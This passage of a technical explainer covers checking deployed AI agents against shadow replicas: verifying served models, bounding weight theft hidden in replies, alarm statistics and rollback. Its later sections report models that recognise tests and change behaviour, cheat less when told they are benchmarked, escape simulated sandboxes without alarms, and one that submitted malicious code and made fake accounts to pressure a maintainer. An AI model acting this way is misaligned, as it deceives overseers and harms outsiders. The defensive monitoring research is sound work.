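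Another option is to ignore individual tokens and test whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. Gao and colleagues developed a test that needs only the text. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), they found that a third of the Llama services they examined deviated from the reference weights. A different test compares one reply from the service with about 100 from a trusted copy and checks how the service's reply ranks among the model's probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues report that this second test can't reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original, whereas Token-DiFR can within a few thousand tokens.

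The simplest test without a seed measures how probable the reply's tokens are on average, according to the trusted copy. It needs five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect compression. A provider could hide the compression by lowering the temperature until the average matched the expected value. In the worked example, this test would accept "approve".

Newer sample-based tests are much better than these early ones. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest services tested. It needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to a different model.

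Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, developed a test that also works on closed models. They ask a model factual questions near the limit of its knowledge and look for answers that it repeats reliably, including wrong ones. The test caught all 155 substitutions they tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Seven of the 28 services they surveyed were inconsistent with the model they were supposed to be running. Once they had recorded a set of trusted answers, each check of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

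This is the most practical method for the invoice company, which rents its model. However, the questions are unrelated to invoices, so the test can show that the service is running the right model but not that a particular approval came from it.

### Limiting the theft of model weights

Seed-matched replay can also limit how quickly someone can steal a model. Someone who controls a server could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary replies by choosing among plausible tokens. Rinberg and colleagues propose logging every prompt, reply and seed, then having a separate trusted server replay a random sample.

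Their bound does not depend on how the thief hides the data. Let $A_t$ be the set of tokens that the trusted server would accept at position $t$. A choice among $|A_t|$ tokens can carry at most $\log_2 |A_t|$ bits, so the most that a reply can leak without a rejected token is

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

A position where the server would accept only one token cannot leak any information. In the experiments, rounding left more than one possible token at only about 2% of positions. A 500-token reply with two acceptable tokens at each of ten positions, and one everywhere else, can leak at most 10 bits. Without any check, each token could be chosen freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 and carry about 17 bits, so the same reply could leak about 8,600 bits.

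For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues found that a checked reply could carry less than 0.5% of what an unchecked one could. If a company sends out 1,000 gigabytes of replies a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured slowdowns of 146 to 254 times across six models on ordinary prompts, but only 60 to 118 times on less predictable text.

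The limit applies only to data hidden in the replies. It assumes that the thief has no other way to get data out, cannot alter the logs or the trusted server, and cannot predict which replies the company will check. It limits how fast data can leak, so it protects something as large as a full set of weights much better than a password. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combined evidence from many replies but still missed some slow leaks over 250 replies.

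*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proposes using a similar limit to verify agreements about how AI computing power may be used.

### What a match establishes

A low average gap over enough tokens is strong evidence that the replies came from the specified model, with the specified settings and input. The comparison can therefore reveal some tampering with the input. If an intruder adds an instruction to the prompt after the company has logged it, the trusted copy receives a different prompt from the deployed model, and mismatches should become more common. But if a supplier hides the same instruction in an invoice, the log includes it, so both models receive it and the tokens can match perfectly even when the agent follows the instruction.

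Seed-matched replay also misses the agent's own mistakes, because the trusted copy repeats them, even those caused by unlucky sampling. A company that uses it to check its servers still needs a different replica to check its agent's decisions.

Bad behaviour that comes from the model's weights also passes the check, as long as the servers run the model faithfully. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. If someone had trained the invoice agent's model to favour one supplier, the trusted copy would favour that supplier too.

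## Setting the alarm and acting on it

Once an operator has measured baseline disagreement, it has to decide which divergences a person should review. That choice depends mostly on how rare the fault is.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the invoice company's two copies diverge on 5% of runs where nothing is wrong. Suppose also that the deployed agent seriously misbehaves in one of the day's 10,000 runs, for example by obeying a command hidden in an invoice, and that the comparison catches such a run 80% of the time. If every divergence raises an alarm, the company gets about 500 false alarms a day and 0.8 true ones, so about 0.16% of alarms are real.

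Write $p$ for the share of runs that misbehave, $d$ for the chance of catching one and $f$ for the rate of benign divergence. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

At five minutes per alarm, clerks would spend about 42 hours a day on checks. A more sensitive comparison would barely help, since catching every bad run would raise the real share only to 0.2%. Reducing benign divergence does far more:

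| Benign divergence | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.16% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1.6% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 14% |
| 0.008% | 0.8 | 50% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer systems, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in its performance. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

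Ordinary mistakes by the deployed agent were common in the first invoice example, so a clerk who checked the 380 divergences found one in almost a third of them. The same comparison can therefore be a good check on quality but a very poor detector of rare misbehaviour.

A second replica removes fewer false alarms than it would if benign divergences were spread randomly across invoices, because copies disagree mostly on doubtful cases. If all 500 false alarms came from 1,000 doubtful invoices on which any two copies disagree half the time, the second replica would confirm 250 of them. With random divergences, it would confirm only 5%, or 25.

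Other kinds of monitor can have very low alarm rates. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI checked tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or less than one per 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The system also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this comparison leaves out any problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

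### Fixed thresholds and thresholds set for each run

Some comparisons produce a distance, such as how far apart two messages are in meaning, instead of a yes or no. The operator then has to choose the distance at which to raise an alarm. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested two ways of choosing it.

In the experiment, a computer's owner may lie about what a language model wrote. A checker reruns the model several times on the same input and takes the median distance between the claimed answer and the reruns. To set a distance threshold, Alimoğlu had Claude Sonnet 5 answer 30 factual questions three times each. On half of the questions, a threshold of 0.608 best separated answers to the same question from answers to different ones. On the other half, 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers fell within that threshold, and 104 of 105 pairs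 of unrelated answers fell outside it.

But unrelated answers are easy to reject. Alimoğlu then had the model write confident but false answers to the question asked, and the same threshold let through 27 of 29. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles. It was only 0.115 from a correct rerun, because the distance depends much more on a text's topic than on its claims.

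More reruns did not catch more false answers. With one rerun, 26 false answers fell within the threshold, compared with 27 with five reruns. The typical false answer was at a distance of 0.240 from the reruns, well inside the threshold, and extra reruns only measure that distance more precisely.

The weakness was the threshold itself. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 from the reruns, but a single threshold has to be loose enough for the question on which the model varies most. Alimoğlu's alternative derives a new threshold each time from how much the reruns differ among themselves. If $D$ is the set of distances between every pair of reruns, the checker accepts the claimed answer when

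$$\text{median distance to the reruns} \le \text{mean}(D) + \text{standard deviation}(D)$$

Suppose three reruns of a message to a supplier are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11 apart. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation about 0.02, so the threshold, their sum, is about 0.10, and a message 0.24 away raises an alarm. If the reruns were 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50 apart, the threshold would be 0.47 and the same message would pass.

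With five reruns, this rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest answers, 0.437, caught only nine false ones, even though Alimoğlu chose it after seeing the results. An attacker who knew the new rule and submitted the most promising of four false answers was still caught in 11 of 15 attempts, partly because the checker draws its reruns after the attacker has committed to an answer. The reversed battles passed under both rules.

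The rule needs enough reruns to estimate the spread. With three reruns, it rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. With five, it made no errors, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%, or 2,000 false alarms a day at the invoice company. Rerunning every invoice five times would also be expensive, so the rule is better suited to rechecking runs that a single replica has already flagged.

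The same idea applies to decisions. If five replicas all question an invoice that the deployed agent approved, the approval is more suspicious than if the replicas split three to two.

### Adding up evidence over many runs

A lasting fault may make each run only slightly more likely to diverge, in which case no single run justifies an alarm but many together can. Running an ordinary statistical test on recent divergences after each new run produces too many false alarms, because every extra test is another chance for random variation to look significant. A company that tested each day's runs separately at the usual 5% level would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks.

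*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers and found that a standard test, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of sequences where nothing had changed.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this with an e-process, a running score for the evidence that something has changed. They developed it to detect stolen model weights hidden in replies, but the arithmetic works for any yes-or-no flag. The score starts at 1, and after each run the monitor multiplies it by

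$$1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the run was flagged and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the benign rate of flags, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score reacts.

With $q = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2$, a flagged run multiplies the score by $1 + 2 \times 0.95 = 2.9$, and an unflagged run multiplies it by $1 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.9$. If nothing is wrong, the average multiplier is $0.05 \times 2.9 + 0.95 \times 0.9 = 1$, so the score does not rise on average.

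The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, because a higher chance would make the average final amount more than $1. So an alarm set at 200 has at most a 0.5% chance of ever going off by mistake, however long the company watches and however often it checks the score.

If the true rate of divergence rises to 20%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of

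$$0.2\ln 2.9 + 0.8\ln 0.9 \approx 0.129$$

per run. The alarm level is $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$, so at average growth the alarm takes about 41 runs. Five flagged runs in a row would trigger it at once, since $2.9^5$ is about 205.

The choice of $\lambda$ determines which changes the monitor can detect. At $\lambda = 2$, the score tends to grow only if the rate exceeds about 9%. For a rate $r$, the fastest growth comes from

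$$\lambda = \frac{r - q}{q(1-q)}$$

For a rise to 7%, this gives $\lambda \approx 0.42$ and an alarm after about 1,400 runs, still well within a day. The operator doesn't know $r$ in advance, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimate it from earlier runs. They set $\lambda$ to zero when the estimate is no higher than $q$, and cap it so that one unflagged run can never cut the score by more than half. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is poor, as long as the monitor fixes $\lambda$ before it receives the next run's result.

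The value of $q$ also needs care, because a small sample can make the benign rate look too low. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 trusted replies to define seven kinds of flag and another 125 to measure how often each occurred. They set $q$ for each flag to a cautious upper limit on its rate. With their settings, even a flag that never appeared in the second 125 replies gets a $q$ of about 5.6%. The chance that any of the seven limits is too low is at most 0.5%, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%.

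### What the e-process caught and missed

Each of the seven flags recorded whether a reply contained a token that differed from the trusted copy's by more than a certain gap. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran a separate score for each flag and averaged the scores. When the attacker didn't know the random seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 test sequences for each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 replies. It raised no alarms in the matching honest sequences. For comparison, they tried an alarm triggered by the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method would class as dangerous. It went off in every honest sequence and missed all of these attacks.

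An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied, which is where mismatches also occur without an attack. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this attacker in every sequence at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies, but in only 5.6% of sequences at 0.010 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the attacker at any rate tested, including 0.030 bits per token, or about 15 bits in a 500-token reply. That model produces more large mismatches when it is working correctly, so the values of $q$ were already high and the attack added little to them.

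The 1,000 sequences were also reshuffled samples of the same 250 replies. They show that the order of replies hardly matters, but not how the method would perform on another company's traffic.

A long quiet period also makes the score slow to react to a fault. With $\lambda$ fixed at 2, the score shrinks by nearly 5% per run while nothing is wrong. After one ordinary day, it would be so small that if a fault raised divergence to 20%, it would take about 3,600 runs just to bring the score back to 1.

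Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a score that in effect starts afresh at every run, in case the change begins there. In the notation above, the new score is

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(A_t - q)\bigr)$$

with $M_0 = 0$. Adding 1 each time keeps old quiet periods from burying new evidence, but the guarantee is weaker. An alarm level of 200 ensures only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 200 runs, which could mean 50 a day at the invoice company. For an average of at least 30 days, the level has to be 300,000. A rise to 20% would then take up to about 98 runs to detect at average growth, which is a small price.

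Zhou and colleagues' full method also learns which feature of the data has changed. In one version, a language model proposes candidate features. They tested the method on three real datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, and it detected changes faster than monitors that tracked a fixed feature. The method estimates normal behaviour from a sample, so its guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows, though 30 examples were enough in their tests.

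### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that ordinary work still looks as it did during calibration. A batch of credit notes, on which the copies normally disagree more, can therefore set off an alarm just as a fault would.

Scoring each type of task separately solves this and makes small faults easier to find. In Li's tests, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors did. But ten monitors with a 1% false-alarm risk each could have a combined risk of 10%. Raising each alarm level from 200 to 2,000 and calibrating more cautiously would bring the total back to 1%, though a rise in disagreement to 20% would then take about 59 runs to detect instead of 41.

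The company has to recalibrate whenever it remeasures the baseline, and perhaps also when it moves the monitor to another computer. In an early version of Alimoğlu's experiment, two honest answers to one question were 0.95 apart because the program running the model had picked up settings from the machine it was on.

### Holding an action or reviewing it later

Tracking the divergence rate cannot stop a single bad payment. One misbehaving run a day raises the rate from 5% to about 5.01%, which is too small a change to detect. To prevent the bad payment, the company has to hold each payment until the two copies have been compared, and send it to a clerk if they disagree. Alternatively, it can release payments immediately and review divergences afterwards.

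Holding a payment adds little delay when the copies agree, since the copies can run at the same time and only the final action has to wait. But each false alarm delays payment to a genuine supplier. At a 5% disagreement rate, holding all 10,000 invoices would leave about 500 a day waiting for a clerk. Holding only the 200 payments that go to new accounts or exceed a certain amount would leave about ten, if the copies disagreed on those at the same rate.

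Which actions to hold depends largely on whether the company can undo them. Zhai (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sorts an agent's actions into those that are harmless to repeat, those it can reverse, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, say an action can be fully reversed only if someone recorded the earlier state, the person or agent responsible has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By that standard, deleting a message to a supplier does not fully reverse sending it if the supplier has already read it.

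| Invoice action | Can the company undo it? | When to compare the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a record in its own systems | There is normally nothing to undo | Later, on a sample |
| Query or reject a bill | Mostly, by correcting the decision and accepting some delay | Later the same day |
| Pay a small bill to a known account | Often, through a refund or a credit on the next bill | Later, on a sample |
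| Pay a large bill or a new account | Perhaps not | Before the payment leaves |

Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs from two agent benchmarks. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and the rules would have held it in all 29. A simpler rule that held every action classed as a change would have held it in 18. Their rules would have caught the other 11 only because they treat a web visit as a possible leak. These results are projections from recordings, so they don't show how an agent would have continued after being stopped.

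The rules would also have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run, or some 16,000 a day for staff at the invoice company. A replica could answer most of them by agreeing with the deployed agent, so clerks would review only the disagreements.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests live checks directly, but it uses a second model that reads the run, not a replica that repeats it. Canale and Soulis recorded agents handling refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. The second model could replace one action per run, just before an irreversible step, and the agent then continued. The runs included 62 that would have failed without intervention and 25 that would have succeeded.

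The best of five supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.5 percentage points. It intervened needlessly in 2 of the 25 good runs, while the worst supervisor did so in 8. The needless interventions did almost no harm in this simulation, but Gemini's 8% false-alarm rate would mean 800 held invoices a day. The supervisors' task was also easier than it would be in live work, because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. The checks also used many output tokens, an average of about 59,000 per run for Gemini.

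A reviewer has more information after a run ends than during it. When four of the models diagnosed the same failures from complete records, knowing that each run had failed, three of them produced repairs that worked about as well as their live interventions. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did clearly better with the complete records, improving success by 45.2 points compared with 30.6 live. During live runs it had tended to intervene too early, often by making the agent read another document, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. Success at reviewing old runs is therefore weak evidence that a model can decide what to hold during a live one.

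### How many runs to replay

Reviewing later also allows the company to replay only a sample. Suppose it replays a share $s$ of its runs and the comparison flags a fault with probability $d$. If a fault occurs in $n$ runs, the chance of flagging it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - sd)^n$$

With $d = 60\%$:

| Share replayed | Replays a day | Fault occurs once | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
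| 5% | 500 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 12% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 60% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a replay costs 10 cents, a 5% sample costs $50 a day and a full replay costs $1,000. The sample is good value for catching a fault that keeps recurring, but it has only a 5% chance of including any single act, so the company could replay every payment to a new account and a small random sample of everything else.

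The 95% figure assumes that the comparison has an independent 60% chance of flagging each occurrence. If the replica shares the fault, the comparison may miss all 100. Even if the fault is flagged, a clerk would have to recognise its three or so flags among the roughly 25 benign divergences that the 500 replays would produce. The e-process can help here, but it uses only replayed runs, so collecting 41 replays at a 5% sampling rate takes about 820 invoices.

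In Li's monitor, a cheap model grades every answer, and an expensive one grades a share that rises from a minimum towards 100% as the score for accumulated evidence nears the alarm level. With a minimum of 5% and an alarm at 200, a score of 100 would raise the share to 52.5%. This method cost 21% to 28% as much as having the expensive model grade everything, compared with up to 43% for fixed sampling rates. But it was slower to raise an alarm, and on the faintest decline it did no better than a fixed rate that cost the same.

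### Tracing an alarm to its cause

After an alarm, the company should first save both traces, along with the instructions, memory and tool results behind them. It can then rerun each copy on the same input, perhaps 20 times. If the deployed agent repeats the suspect approval in only one run, the original was probably due to chance, but if it does so in 18, the cause is still present.

A failure that doesn't recur when a task is rerun may still have been real. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures by groups of agents working on web tasks. Rerunning a task from the start at temperature zero reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded model and tool results up to a chosen step, then running live from there, raised that to 81%. Even with replay, only 52% of the failures recurred in all three attempts.

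The next step is to swap one component at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes tools that can redraw a decision, force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the context or change the model, and then let the agent continue. Suppose the deployed agent approves a small overcharge that the replica questions. The counts below are invented.

| Set-up | Approvals in 20 reruns |
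|---|---|
| Deployed agent, unchanged | 18 |
| With the replica's model and servers | 17 |
| With the replica's instructions | 18 |
| With the replica's tool results | 18 |
| With the replica's memory | 2 |
| Replica, unchanged | 1 |

The cause is in the memory. If the memory holds 64 notes and one of them is the cause, the company can find that note in six rounds by removing half of the remaining candidates each time.

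The unchanged rows matter because agents sometimes recover by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step with the agent's own original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They therefore count only a change's improvement over such a restart. In one case, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Replacing the email led to success in five of five continuations, compared with one of five when the agent sent the original again. A different refund, which another model proposed as a fix, led to success in none of five, compared with three of five for the original action at that step.

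Swaps can mislead when two causes interact. If an approval requires both a bad note and a new instruction, removing either one prevents it, so each seems to be the sole cause. If either is enough alone, removing only one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Adding the deployed agent's components to the replica one at a time distinguishes the two cases.

Finding the responsible step within a run is harder, because restarting from an early step also redraws every later decision. Shah therefore looks for the last step where redrawing still changes the outcome. If redrawing the choice of lookup often prevents a duplicate payment, but redrawing the approval never does, the mistake lies in the lookup. Shah has checked this rule only on artificial examples with a known cause.

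The three faults in Claude Code affected different users at different times, so Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. Two unrelated experiments then made the memory bug harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. A diagnostic rerun therefore needs the same settings and experiments as the run that failed.

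The replica may also have changed. Li's solution is for the company to run its replica at regular intervals on a fixed set of items that people have already answered. New kinds of invoice can't affect the results on this set, so any shift must come from the replica or the system that runs it. Li tested the method on a grading model rather than a replica. With 200 items, and one re-graded after every five new answers, the monitor detected a real version change in all 60 trials. With 50 items, re-graded a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed a simulated change in the grader to the product in 48 of 60 trials.

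To determine which decision was right, a clerk has to compare the invoice with the order, the delivery record and past payments, preferably without knowing which copy made which decision.

### Pausing, rolling back or accepting the change

If the deployed agent was wrong and the cause is still present, the company should pause the type of action affected while it investigates. If only payments to new accounts are in doubt, for example, the agent can keep handling other bills. Once the company knows the cause, it can restore the last sound version of the faulty component, such as the memory from before the bad note.

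Restoring the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. The company has to review the agent's decisions since the fault began, including those on which the copies agreed, and correct any mistakes. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that automate part of this. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and carries these out in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate agent to undo. The reverse order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the agent changed a supplier's account number and then scheduled a payment, the company should cancel the payment before it restores the number.

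Undoing an action can also destroy good work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy, they erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. This didn't happen when they restored only files that nobody had changed since the agent's edit. Merging the versions also worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

If the deployed agent was right, the divergence may reflect an approved improvement or a better memory. The company can then accept the change, update the replica, measure the baseline again and restart the score at 1. It should not do this merely to silence an alarm, because the new baseline would include the fault. Each restart also brings a new risk of a false alarm. If that risk is 1% per restart, twelve restarts in a year carry a total risk of up to 12%.

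## Agents that can tell a test from the real deployment

The comparisons described so far rely on an agent behaving the same way whether or not its actions take effect. Language models are getting better at recognising tests, so a copy might work out that it is the replica and behave differently.

Situational awareness is a model's grasp of its own circumstances. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) measures it by asking models which stage of development they are in, such as training or deployment, and whether anything is monitoring them. Evaluation awareness is the part that concerns tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's ability to recognise a test when asked from its tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests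 new models, also treats the two separately in Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

A replica handles real invoices, so it has fewer clues that it isn't in the real deployment than a model facing a test someone wrote. How well the monitor works depends on whether a copy can tell that its own actions have no effect.

### Four ways an agent could behave

Suppose someone has secretly trained the invoice agent's model to approve inflated bills from one supplier. The monitor's output depends on how the model behaves as the deployed agent and as a shadow replica.

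| How the agent behaves | Replica | Deployed agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well in the sandbox, badly in deployment | Queries the inflated bill | Approves it | The copies diverge, and a clerk can find the fault |
| Well in both, because it expects a comparison | Queries it | Queries it | The copies agree, and no harm occurs |
| Badly in both | Approves it | Approves it | The copies agree, and the fault stays hidden |
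| Badly in deployment, but rarely enough to pass for chance | Queries every inflated bill | Approves two a day | Divergence rises slightly |

The best reason to run a shadow replica is to catch an agent that misbehaves only in deployment. Such an agent would pass any test in the sandbox, but comparing its live decisions with its good behaviour there exposes the misbehaviour.

If an agent always expects to be compared with its copy, the monitor finds no disagreement to flag, and the company doesn't learn what the agent would do if it stopped expecting a comparison. If an agent misbehaves the same way in both roles, the copies still agree. This is a common-mode failure, and a clerk would have to check the agent's decisions directly to find it.

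Two bad approvals a day are hard to notice among 380 ordinary divergences, a count that varies by about 19 from day to day. Even over a year, the excess would be only about two standard deviations. But if the favoured supplier sends 50 bills a day, those bills would normally produce about 19 divergences in ten days. The bad approvals would raise that to about 39, an increase of more than four standard deviations. Evidence gathered over time can therefore expose this agent if the company counts divergences separately for each supplier.

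### What the comparison depends on

Even when an agent misbehaves only in deployment, comparing it with its replica works only if both copies have equivalent information about the task. If the replica's records lack the purchase order for an inflated bill, the replica will query the bill because the order is missing, and the disagreement won't be evidence of the agent's intentions.

The agent must also be able to tell which copy it is. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the principle that an agent's output can depend on its input only through distinctions the agent can draw. If nothing in the replica's inputs distinguishes them from the deployed agent's, the copies may still differ through random sampling, but they cannot follow one policy in the sandbox and another in live work. The inputs therefore have to match in everything relevant to the invoice but differ in something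 else that shows the agent which copy it is.

An agent can also get its role wrong. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

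Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An agent that mistakes live work for a simulation may misbehave both as the deployed agent and as the replica, so the copies agree. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The invoice company should therefore investigate a replica that misbehaves, even if the deployed agent handled the same invoice correctly.

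Finally, the harmful act must appear in the records the monitor compares. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a UK AISI experiment in which researchers had models try to leave simulated sandboxes. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. That monitor judged each run on its own. A monitor that compared an agent with its replica could catch an escape only if the replica stayed inside and the records were detailed enough to show the difference.

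### A replica that is only more cautious

A replica that suspects it is being tested may take more care. Suppose it suspects a test on 900 of the 9,000 bills it would normally approve each day, and queries a tenth of those 900. That adds 90 divergences a day, almost five standard deviations, although the deployed agent has done nothing wrong.

If the company measured its baseline with one copy in the sandbox, the baseline already includes this effect. But how often the model suspects a test can change when the model is updated. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. An update that causes a similar increase could trigger an alarm on the day the company installs it.

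Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. A replica that misreads its situation like this could take a risk that the deployed agent avoids.

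### How often models recognise a test

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. AUC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The writing style of the model that produced a record also affected the answers. Every model in one comparison rated Claude Opus 4.5's records as the most like real use, so a measured rate of test awareness partly reflects how the deployed agent writes.

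Newer models often suspect, unprompted, that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The suspicion was correct, since the test was checking whether the model behaved as intended. But the model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't show how often it has the same thought in live work. If that rate were also 96%, the thought wouldn't help the model tell a test from deployment.

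In a June 2026 OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with its replayed replies to real conversations and its runs on six groups of traditional tests. They then used separate GPT-5.2 calls to judge each record.

| Share of records in which | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge classed the record as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
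| The model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasoned about the process overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The judge's answers would be almost useless for recognising a replay. In an equal mix of real and replayed conversations, 49% of those the judge classed as tests would be replays. For the later GPT-5.4, the rate predicted from replays was 2.7 mentions of a test per 100,000 responses, and the rate in real use was 2.2.

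These results are encouraging for a replica that works on real inputs, but they cover only single replies in ChatGPT conversations. The judge relied mostly on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions, which a replay of ordinary conversation rarely contains. An agent that takes 50 steps with stand-in tools has many more chances to detect something odd. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the best AUC was 0.83 overall but 0.95 on agent runs.

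Anthropic's latest figures show how often its models appeared to treat a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits, Anthropic found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A company can't use the 43% to predict how often its replica would diverge, because the audits were not live work and some of the affected choices may have been minor.

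Other developers' models also recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of evaluation awareness by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned a test about as often in safety evaluations as in live traffic, except in evaluations that try to trick the model into breaking its rules.

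### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. The Beam report warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of the test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos behaved as though it knew about a test but showed no sign of this in its written reasoning.

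A model can also say it suspects a test but behave as it otherwise would, so the comparison is still valid. Cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". The invoice company could estimate it by checking whether the copies diverge more often on runs where the replica mentions a test, although harder or stranger invoices might cause both the mention and the divergence.

Experiments that change only the model's belief about whether it is being tested give better evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, which took only a few days, very tentative.

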